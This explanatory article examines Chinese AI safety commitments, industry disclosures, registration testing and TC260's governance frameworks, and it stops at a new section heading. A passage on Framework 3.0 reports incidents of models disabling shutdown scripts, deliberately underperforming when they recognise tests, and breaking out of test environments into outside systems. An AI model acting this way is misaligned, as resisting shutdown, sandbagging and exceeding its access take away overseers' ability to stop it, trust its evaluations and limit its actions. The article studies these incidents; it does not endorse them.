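# Safety commitments and alignment research at Chinese AI labs and institutes

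## The question and the main organisations

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and dominate the supply of strong models that anyone can download. Since 2024, a body of work on AI safety has emerged alongside this industry. AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai published a framework for extreme risks, and universities regularly published papers. In 2026, several companies wrote risk policies and set up safety teams.

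Observers outside China disagree about how to interpret this work. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and censorship, disputed this, arguing that the Chinese state's notion of a safe model puts the regime's political security first. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* shows a similar split over diplomacy. Critics expect Beijing to use safety talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls, while others answer that Chinese officials have grown more attentive to the risks as the models have improved. The question is whether the work shows that safety is a real priority for the people who run Chinese AI laboratories, or mainly reflects legal obligations and a wish to look responsible abroad.

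### The basic terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A developer first trains a language model to predict large amounts of text, after which it can continue harmful text about as readily as harmless text. Further training then encourages the behaviour the developer wants, for instance by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment can fail without anyone noticing. If the raters like confident answers, the model may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. The definition also doesn't specify whose intentions count. Much the same training can teach a model to refuse to give bomb-making instructions or to avoid discussing the Tiananmen protests, which is one reason why a count of Chinese "alignment" papers is, by itself, weak evidence of how much safety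 research they contain.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and *frontier risk* means severe harm from such models. European law uses the term "systemic risk" instead, as does DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 treats the two terms as equivalent, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. The policy also distinguishes what a model is able to do, such as deceive people, from what it tends to do, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Testing whether a model can deceive people therefore does not measure its tendency to do so.

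A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, change and run, so the developer cannot recall it. *Guardrails*, the filters and other protections that a company puts around a model it offers as a service, stay on the company's servers. Liu points out that the developer therefore has less influence over how the model is used after its release. This matters more in China than elsewhere. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers of powerful open-weight models, and Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, describes the field of open models as overwhelmingly Chinese.

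### Anquan: one word for safety and security

English-language debates usually distinguish "safety" from "security", but Chinese has one everyday word for both, 安全 (*anquan*). Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, explains the difference in *此安全非彼安全* (2026; English title *Not All Anquan Is the Same*). In Zhao's account, safety concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that something in the surroundings may do to the system. It is a safety problem if a car's cameras misjudge a road without any fault or attack. It is a security problem if someone breaks into the car's software, though this can quickly become a safety problem too. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in 2025 marked a shift of mission that is hard to express in standard Chinese vocabulary.

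In official Chinese use, *anquan* ("safety" or "security") also has a political meaning. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They measured which terms appear within about 15 words of "safety" or *anquan* more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The highest-scoring term was "health" in the European texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). The Chinese result is only suggestive, because the score is low, "testing" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225) score almost as high, and "society", which Guo and Zhang had also expected to find near *anquan*, is not in the top five.

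Political requirements are more explicit in product testing. A Chinese standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers of generative AI to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and cover 31 listed risks. Engineers everywhere do similar testing, called red-teaming, in which they ask a model dangerous or trick questions to see whether it gives a harmful answer. But the Chinese standard lists violations of "core socialist values" first. Colville examined a set of sample questions that a body central to drafting the standard had helped write. The set classifies efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity".

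Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, whether they could recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The China Media Project reports that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and praised the government's cultural policy, while Alibaba's model suggested some, including official initiatives. According to *_China_Chatbot_26*, Colville repeated the question to DeepSeek's model five times and got the stock reply three times and a full, fairly neutral answer twice. By the standard of the sample questions, the two full answers would count as safety failures.

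This is a tiny test, and the sample questions were sold as a supplement to the standard rather than as part of it. Testers in London or San Francisco would also recognise some of the 31 risks. Still, a Chinese company can truthfully report that its model passed a safety test when part of that test checked for forbidden political content. Preventing outputs that Chinese rules forbid, including politically sensitive ones, is usually called *content safety*.

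### Who the organisations are

Eight developers matter most. Alibaba (online retail), Baidu (search), Tencent (messaging and games) and ByteDance (the developer of TikTok) are large internet companies for which AI is one business among several. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are younger firms whose main business is their models. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai in English, makes the GLM models. Zhipu's founders came from Tsinghua University, and the company has traded on the stock market since January 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

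All eight are private companies, but a private company in China can still have state investors. State investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round in October 2026, up from 2% of its first, according to figures from The Information cited in Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Outside investors have no votes, except for the national AI fund, according to Zheng's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). Government bodies can also influence Chinese companies without owning shares in them.

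The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the state body with the most direct power. It is the country's main online censor and also regulates AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey, explains that companies need the CAC's review before they can offer a generative AI product to the public. It also covers TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, including the one with the 2,000 questions. The CAC has passed few binding AI rules lately and exerts much of its influence through TC260, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

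The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI models. Companies probably submit to its tests largely because a good score impresses customers. CAICT also runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which issued the December 2024 commitments. AIIA's members include private companies and academic institutions.

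Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute that works mainly to advance Chinese AI and also does some safety research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a similar institute, funded by the Beijing city government and the science ministry. The most active university groups are at Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan, which are public universities where the Communist Party has a large say in management, hiring and research agendas. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counted 24 research groups in the country with a sustained record on frontier safety at the end of 2024, up from 11 in May of that year. Most of the new groups were in universities.

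These bodies overlap a good deal. CAICT both tests companies' models and runs the alliance that companies belong to. According to the China Media Project, ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments also had input into the standard with the 2,000 questions. China has no single government institute like Britain's. A network called the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, serves that role in diplomacy.

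Concordia AI is a private consultancy in Beijing that keeps the fullest English-language record of Chinese AI safety work. It also takes part in that work through its own tests of models and a joint project with CAICT.

### Three explanations and what would tell them apart

There are three possible explanations for this activity. The first is priority, where the people running a laboratory believe that their models could do severe harm and give something up to prevent it. The second is compliance, where a company does only what a regulator demands or is about to demand. The third is international positioning, where the work is meant to make China or a Chinese company look like a responsible partner to foreign governments, researchers and customers. All three can be partly true, even of one document. For example, a research director may worry about loss of control, while the legal department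 needs a written policy and whoever picks the publication date times it for a summit.

Telling the motives apart depends largely on cost. A *costly signal* is an action that someone without the stated aim would be unlikely to take, because it sacrifices money, speed or market share. Suppose a safety measure costs a company *c*, and looking careful is worth *B* to it in sales, goodwill or easier dealings with officials. A company indifferent to the risk takes the measure only if *B* is greater than *c*. A company that also places a value *v* on reducing the risk takes it if *B* + *v* is greater than *c*. The measure therefore separates the two companies only when *c* lies between *B* and *B* + *v*. Both will write and publish a policy, because doing so costs very little. When *B* is very large, because a licence or a whole market depends on the measure, even an expensive measure is poor evidence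 of motive.

A published document is weak evidence of a company's safety practices until someone can check what the company did afterwards. Concordia AI noted that the 2024 commitments came without timelines, and that Chinese companies disclose little about their internal safety practices. Liu ends a report on DeepSeek's policy with the same doubt about voluntary promises in general, especially where safety conflicts with commercial interests. A document is still somewhat useful if it names a threshold, because outsiders can then hold the company to it. A laboratory that publishes nothing may still be doing serious safety work.

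A developer that prioritises safety would probably delay or restrict some releases. For Chinese developers, this can mean giving up some of their reach, since open release has put their technology into workflows around the world, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* describes. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But delays can also have logistical causes. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, it promised the weights by 27 July. Within three days, demand had so far exceeded its computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers, Scientific American reported. The ten-day gap alone does not show whether Moonshot delayed the weights for safety or logistical reasons.

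One would also expect a lab to give safety work staff and computing power, but department names can be misleading. ByteDance created a top-level department for "AI data and safety" in 2026, but the work listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly finding, cleaning and generating training data. The timing of tests is a better guide, because only results published before launch could still have changed the company's decision to launch.

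If the motive is instead compliance, tests would follow the categories of the official standard, and policies would appear shortly before legal deadlines. Developers would put much more effort into the public chatbot, which needs the regulator's approval, than into the downloadable weights. The industry's attention does seem to fit this pattern. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* finds that Chinese experts and companies are occupied mainly with matters such as model filing, content rules and American chip restrictions. A developer that wants European customers must also comply with European law, and DeepSeek's choice of the term "systemic risk" is at least consistent with that motive.

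Evidence of positioning can be found in the dates, language and audience of safety work. Shanghai AI Laboratory published an English-language paper on the risks of Chinese and Western models on 26 July 2025, the day Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan for global AI governance in the same city. Colville observes that the paper left politically sensitive content off its list of risks. An earlier body, the Chinese AI Safety Network, had a website only in English, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites this as a reason to doubt its importance inside China. The website is better evidence of positioning than the paper, because laboratories in every country save papers for big conferences and a Shanghai institute has an obvious reason to publish during Shanghai's largest AI event. Whether the work continues after the conference is more telling than when a paper was published.

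If a company worked on risks that no regulator asks about, that would be strong evidence that it prioritises safety, but regulators' concerns change. In February 2024 a TC260 document encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, without prescribing any tests for them, and a later draft of the national standard omitted the passage. The final national standards covered only current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. By September 2026 a Concordia AI brief in *AI Safety in China* had a headline saying that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Testing models for loss of control is therefore weaker evidence if a company starts in late 2026, when it may simply be responding to the regulator, than if it did so in 2024, when no official required it.

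## What Chinese companies promised in 2024 and how they reported on it

On 21 May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The 15 other signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. By signing, Zhipu accepted a duty to look for severe risks, which no Chinese official yet required. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and doubts that a lack of interest explains the others' absence.

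Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, added their names to the list on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open models. Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI joined on the same day, bringing the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese.

By then the 17 companies had also signed the AIIA's domestic commitments. The two documents share a lot of wording but contain different commitments.

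### What the Seoul signatories promised

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. It has to explain how it chose them and give specific examples, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. The company promises to continue with a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can achieve that. It also promises to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

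The thresholds in published frameworks usually concern what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the common ones: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, a model copying itself without human assistance, and the automation of AI research. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company adds filters and tests again. If people can still get the instructions, the company has promised not to release the model. The rule is stricter for an open-weight developer, which would have to judge the risk more or less as if the filters didn't exist.

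The Seoul commitments let each company pick its own thresholds, so it can set them at levels its models won't reach for years. No inspector checks the results, and companies face no penalty for breaking their promises. They may also withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, though they should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. METR's December 2025 review lists twelve companies with frontier safety policies, all among the 17 signatories from other countries. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among six signatories that had published nothing. The other three are Inflection AI, France's Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung published documents, but not frameworks for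 severe risks from frontier models. Three companies are too few to support a claim about Chinese developers in general, and the failure to publish was not limited to them.

Late signing doesn't explain it either. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the deadline, which they could hardly have met, but Nvidia and Magic AI joined at the same time and both are among METR's twelve. Zhipu had almost nine months before the deadline, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, had called robust safety measures imperative in the UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

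This does not fit well with two of the three explanations of Chinese safety work. A company that took severe risks seriously would presumably want to work out its limits, and a company that mainly wanted to impress foreign governments could have done so just by publishing a document. Perhaps the Chinese signatories thought few people abroad would notice. They may also have been reluctant to publish a limit that a rival or an official could later quote against them. Several Chinese developers did write risk policies in 2026, long after the Paris deadline.

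### The Chinese commitments, clause by clause

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with a list of signatories under their registered names, some of which are hard to recognise in English. DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest, MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other signatories that develop widely used models are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu and 01.AI. Ant Group (payments), SenseTime and Megvii (image recognition), iFlytek (speech technology), Fourth Paradigm (business software) and 360 (security) also signed, as did two state-owned telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary).

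Of the eight main Chinese developers, only Moonshot is missing from the AIIA list of signatories. StepFun, another model start-up, did not sign either. But in July 2025 its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the "Shanghai Consensus", in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines that outsiders could verify. A company's absence from the AIIA list is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders think about risk.

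The commitments have six clauses. Under the first, a company names a person responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialist team and manages risk from development through to use. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate" measures when it releases a model openly. An outsider could in principle check whether the person and the team exist, but a company could satisfy this clause with a team that has no say over any launch. CAICT acknowledges that safety teams can lack influence, saying that a small department can hardly move a large group. According to its January 2026 report on safety governance, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business unit, while managing AI also involves the research, legal and IT departments.

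In the second clause, companies promise to have experts red-team their models before each release or update, which is a real obligation for firms that update models every few weeks. But the priorities are a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could meet these priorities by checking whether its model gives patients and bank customers sound answers, without testing whether it could help someone attack a power grid. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, agreed to red-team for "severe and novel threats".

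The third clause covers data security. Signatories promise to watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns a hidden flaw. They also promise to encrypt business data and to stop models from leaking users' private information. The fourth clause covers the software and hardware on which AI systems run. The companies agree to monitor their systems, carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and have a plan for incidents.

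These two clauses are more detailed than the Seoul text on the same subjects. In Xingyu Zhao's terms, they mostly concern security rather than safety. A cloud company also has to do much of this work anyway to keep its customers. Neither clause mentions model weights, which the Seoul signatories promise to protect from thieves and their own staff.

Under the fifth clause, companies disclose how they govern safety and describe their models' capabilities, areas of use and limits. They can inform the public of risks through model documentation or a service agreement, so a paragraph in the terms of use might be enough.

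The sixth clause commits companies to safety research. They are to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and in embodied intelligence, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. They also promise to share their findings with the public. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the closest the commitments come to addressing frontier risks such as loss of control. Companies promise to research the problem, but the clause doesn't set out what they should do if they find something alarming.

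| Duty | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable severe risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no link to severe harm |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Published framework | Due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None; disclosure of governance measures, with no date |
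| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release or update, with a focus on reasoning and everyday fields of use |
| Responsible staff | Roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | A named leader and a specialist team |
| Outside assessors | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | No mention |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights, safeguards against insiders | Protection of data, software and hardware, plus an incident plan |
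| Open release | No separate duty | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Penalty | None | None |

### A baseline is not a threshold

Singer compared the two documents a month after the Chinese one appeared, found "sometimes identical language" and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. Singer is probably right. The documents are most alike on teams, testing and openness, which a company can make promises about without putting a product at risk. The AIIA text includes no duty to stop and no deadline for publishing anything.

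The closest thing to a threshold is the "baseline" in the first clause. CAICT's Chinese wording, repeated in a later version of the clause, describes baselines "that fit actual needs", and each company decides what its needs are. A baseline might be that a chatbot refuses a certain share of forbidden requests. The commitments don't prevent a company from releasing a model that falls below its baseline. They also don't require the company to publish the baseline, whereas a Seoul threshold has to appear in the framework.

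Enforcement is just as weak. The signatories declare themselves "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", but there is no auditor, complaints procedure or provision for expelling a company that ignores its promises.

Singer suggests that red lines were left out because they could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. A crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had had lasting effects. This explanation is plausible for late 2024, but state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own red lines only seven months later, so they can't have been politically unacceptable in themselves. Getting 17 competing companies to accept a limit may simply be harder than having one research institute write its own.

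Companies were also under more pressure to sign than the commitments' weak formal status suggests. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and Singer points out that the alliance's earlier work has foreshadowed regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a "self-discipline" pledge, which became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembers this has good reason to sign the next pledge, whatever it thinks about the risks. Signing requires little of the company, pleases a ministry, and may bring some influence over the eventual rules. In the terms of the cost test, *B* is well above *c* for almost any large Chinese technology company, so the signatures are very little evidence about *v*.

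Singer also thought that a domestic version might lead to more Chinese signatures on international commitments. On this view, an idea must be visibly Chinese in origin before it can last in Chinese policy. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, about two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list ten days after Singer's article, which fits the prediction, but the other 14 AIIA signatories that had not signed at Seoul did not join.

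### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, and in July it opened a website for the examples with the AIIA, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The site listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is among the main developers of frontier models, and Moonshot was still not listed as a signatory.

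In January 2026, CAICT counted 18 companies that had reported on the commitments. If all of them were signatories, four of the 22 did not report. CAICT's report does not name the companies, but a reader's reply to an article on the subject mentions DeepSeek as one of them. The disclosures cover all six clauses and describe safety teams, risk management plans, baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

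There were 43 entries. There would have been 108 if each of the 18 companies had given one example for each of the six clauses. This is only a rough measure of how much each company reported, because some entries may describe what several companies do. Concordia AI read the entries when the site opened and found them brief and "relatively generic", with little detail about individual companies' practices.

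Outsiders can't test a general description. If a company reports only that it red-teams its models before release, readers don't learn which model it tested, what attacks it tried, how many worked, or whether the results changed the launch. A useful entry would name the model, give the test date so that readers could compare it with the release date, and include a result that another laboratory could try to reproduce.

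CAICT's report suggests what Chinese companies are more willing to describe. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform for flaws such as missing access checks, and China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure and services. These measures are specific, and an expert could evaluate at least the Tencent tool, but they are ordinary computer security. The report names committees and offices that organise safety work at Microsoft and IBM, but says only that Tencent, Alibaba and others have also set up governance bodies.

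When CAICT explains how a company should decide which risks to accept, its example of basic limits is Alibaba, which checks products for compliance on personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risks is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though more than a year had passed since 17 Chinese companies promised to set baselines, in a pledge that CAICT drafted. CAICT chose its examples for an industry audience, and Alibaba may have internal rules that it doesn't publish. Still, if one of the 18 companies had disclosed a clear threshold for frontier risk, this would have been the natural place to mention it.

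As far as CAICT's account shows, nobody outside the companies had verified the disclosures. When it presented the follow-up text in July 2025, CAICT said it would use disclosure and "testing and verification" to put the promises into practice. Six months later, it still described verification as a future step, writing that industry could use sandbox trials and cooperation with third parties to make sure that companies' disclosures are true and effective. CAICT has built a safety benchmark of over a million test items with more than 30 other organisations, but a benchmark measures how a model answers. It cannot establish whether a company has a working safety team or whether anyone ran the tests before launch.

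The 18 reports are nevertheless a better record than that of the Seoul commitments, on which none of the three Chinese signatories delivered. This may be because Chinese companies answer to their own industry ministry and ignore foreign governments. CAICT also made an easier request, which could itself explain the result. It asked for examples of good practice, while the Seoul commitments asked for limits on what a company may build. If CAICT asked companies to publish thresholds, their response would help to separate the two explanations.

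### The dispute over the follow-up text

On 26 July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, and representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes presented the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its first five clauses repeat those of the December 2024 commitments, while the sixth is different and the seventh is new.

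Concordia AI judged that the revision put slightly more weight on frontier safety. Under the new sixth clause, companies should assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in unspecified "high-risk scenarios". This presumably covers dangers like the one Yu had warned of at the same session, that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology. But the revision also removed the passage about agents and robots, as Concordia AI noticed. That passage contained the words "uncontrollable elements", so the new text is somewhat stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control.

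In the seventh clause, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety, share their experience and help close the "intelligence divide" between countries, partly through education and training. In the Chinese preamble, keeping such promises is the key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), but CAICT's English version refers to the trust of "the international community". A translator may have chosen that wording without much thought, but it suits a document that CAICT launched before foreign guests.

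Outside China, the framework led to a disagreement about DeepSeek. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described it as a "second round of commitments" from which DeepSeek and others were "conspicuously absent". This suggested that China's best-known AI start-up had backed away from its promises. A commenter replied beneath the article that this was "highly misleading". The commenter argued that the framework was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies naturally hadn't signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had just reported on the original commitments.

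CAICT never published a list of the companies that signed the framework, so the lack of DeepSeek's name is not evidence that it refused to sign. The framework opens in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CAICT's announcement doesn't list companies either, but it mentions further cooperation with "the signatory companies", which most naturally means those that had signed the AIIA commitments. Concordia AI likewise describes the five new companies as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek.

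"Work plan" is a poor description of the framework, though, because the text assigns no tasks and sets no dates. It is written as a promise, with a pledge to treat the clauses as a "code of conduct", and five of the seven clauses restate duties that the companies had already accepted. Elmgren and colleagues had some reason to read it as a new round of commitments, but they were wrong to treat a missing signature as a decision by the company.

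The framework has had little visible effect since. CAICT mentions it in one sentence of the January 2026 report, as a statement of consensus on international cooperation and frontier risks. The 22 signatures counted in the report are for the December 2024 commitments, and that number had not changed since July. CAICT records no signatures for the framework itself, and the company reports described by CAICT follow the six original clauses.

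By autumn 2026 the discussion had largely moved from the commitments to official frameworks and individual companies' actions. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter from May to October cover the regulator's warnings, a new version of TC260's safety framework and the staged release of GLM-5.3, but not the commitments. One headline reports curbs on cyber offence at Kimi, whose maker, Moonshot, was the only major developer to have signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the AIIA's.

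## What the law already requires of Chinese developers

Signing the commitments was voluntary, but even Moonshot needed the regulator's approval before it could offer its Kimi chatbot to the Chinese public. This approval, the main legal check on Chinese language models, is required under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges the country's AI policy in layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The Interim Measures are binding, but most of what officials have written about frontier risk is not.

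### One chatbot's route to registration

The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a language model internally or publish research on it without filing anything. Under Article 17, a public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm. Regulators treat general chatbots as services of this kind.

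The company offering the chatbot applies to the CAC's provincial office, here Zhejiang's, which reviews the application and passes it on to the national regulator. The application includes the company's own safety assessment, its rules for the people who label training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Reviewers also receive accounts so they can question the chatbot themselves. A company that only builds an app on a model someone else has registered follows a shorter procedure.

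TC260's 2024 requirements, on which the national standard of November 2025 builds, set pass marks for the tests. Testers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They then draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. A separate set contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history or ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by blocking every mention of politics.

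Nearly all of the output testing concerns content safety. Of the 31 listed risks, eight come under core socialist values, nine under discrimination, five under commercial wrongdoing and seven under individual rights such as privacy. The remaining two concern accuracy and reliability in specialised services. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others, for a minimum of 1,130. Of these, 400 (35%) concern core socialist values, a group that includes terrorism and obscenity as well as separatism. No group covers loss of control or help with biological weapons.

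If the chatbot fails, the company has to retrain the model or tighten its filters and apply again, and it can't launch in the meantime. With good enough filters, a chatbot can pass even if the underlying model would still produce forbidden text. If such text appears after launch, the company must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

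The CAC counted 302 services that had completed registration by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. The count leaves out failed applications, so it doesn't show how strict the review is.

Registration is compulsory, so it is weak evidence of Chinese developers' motives, but it suggests that they have the means to test for more than the law requires. A company that has staff writing test questions every month, and has trained its model to refuse hundreds of them, could add questions about dangerous biology with modest extra effort. Testing for loss of control would take more work, because testers have to watch what a model does over a long task as well as check its answers.

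The larger gap concerns open-weight models. Registration, the main legal check in China, applies to services, so the Hangzhou start-up could upload its weights without registering them, and anyone could then download the model and remove its guardrails. In 2025, a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts described this exemption for research and open release in *Science*. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the group included Alibaba and DeepSeek staff and presented the exemption as good for innovation, but also acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggested more caution with frontier ones.

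### Loss of control in TC260's frameworks

Frontier risks entered official documents mainly through TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has revised every September since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* matches types of risk with technical and managerial measures. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it already contained a scenario in which future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. This scenario was the last item under ethical risks, and the drafters wrote only that they could not rule it out.

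Version 2.0 added that such a scenario might begin with a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a wider change from a fixed list of risks to a method for managing them over an AI system's whole life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found Alibaba, Huawei, and leading research labs and universities in the framework's acknowledgements, and suggested that the text could become a foundation for later policy. A regulator may therefore later ask Alibaba and Huawei to control risks that they helped describe.

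TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) treats much of this as a present risk rather than a future one. Its list of risks inherent to models includes systems that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of three kinds of incident. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working after an order to shut down. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, probably a reference to the OpenAI agents that got into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. Its preface also warns of recursive self-improvement,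 in which AI speeds up its own development, possibly beyond what people can foresee or control.

The framework acknowledges the weaknesses of open models, but it also faults closed ones, because outsiders can hardly audit them.

The document also serves industrial policy and diplomacy. It calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", and its supply-chain risks include countries using export controls to cut off chips and software, an obvious reference to the United States. It also comes with a full English translation. None of this makes the passages on loss of control insincere.

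Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not binding, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. The national standard for content testing is also formally only a recommendation, but it is compulsory in practice because reviewers rely on it when they decide on registrations. Version 3.0 of the framework could gain similar force without a new law if the CAC asked for evidence on shutdown or deception in the same application file.

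The regulator doesn't seem ready for that yet. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state-media report on the framework's launch, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre said compliance testing was incomplete and still lacked regular expert testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Both organisations helped draft the framework, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

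### Which of the other rules bind anyone

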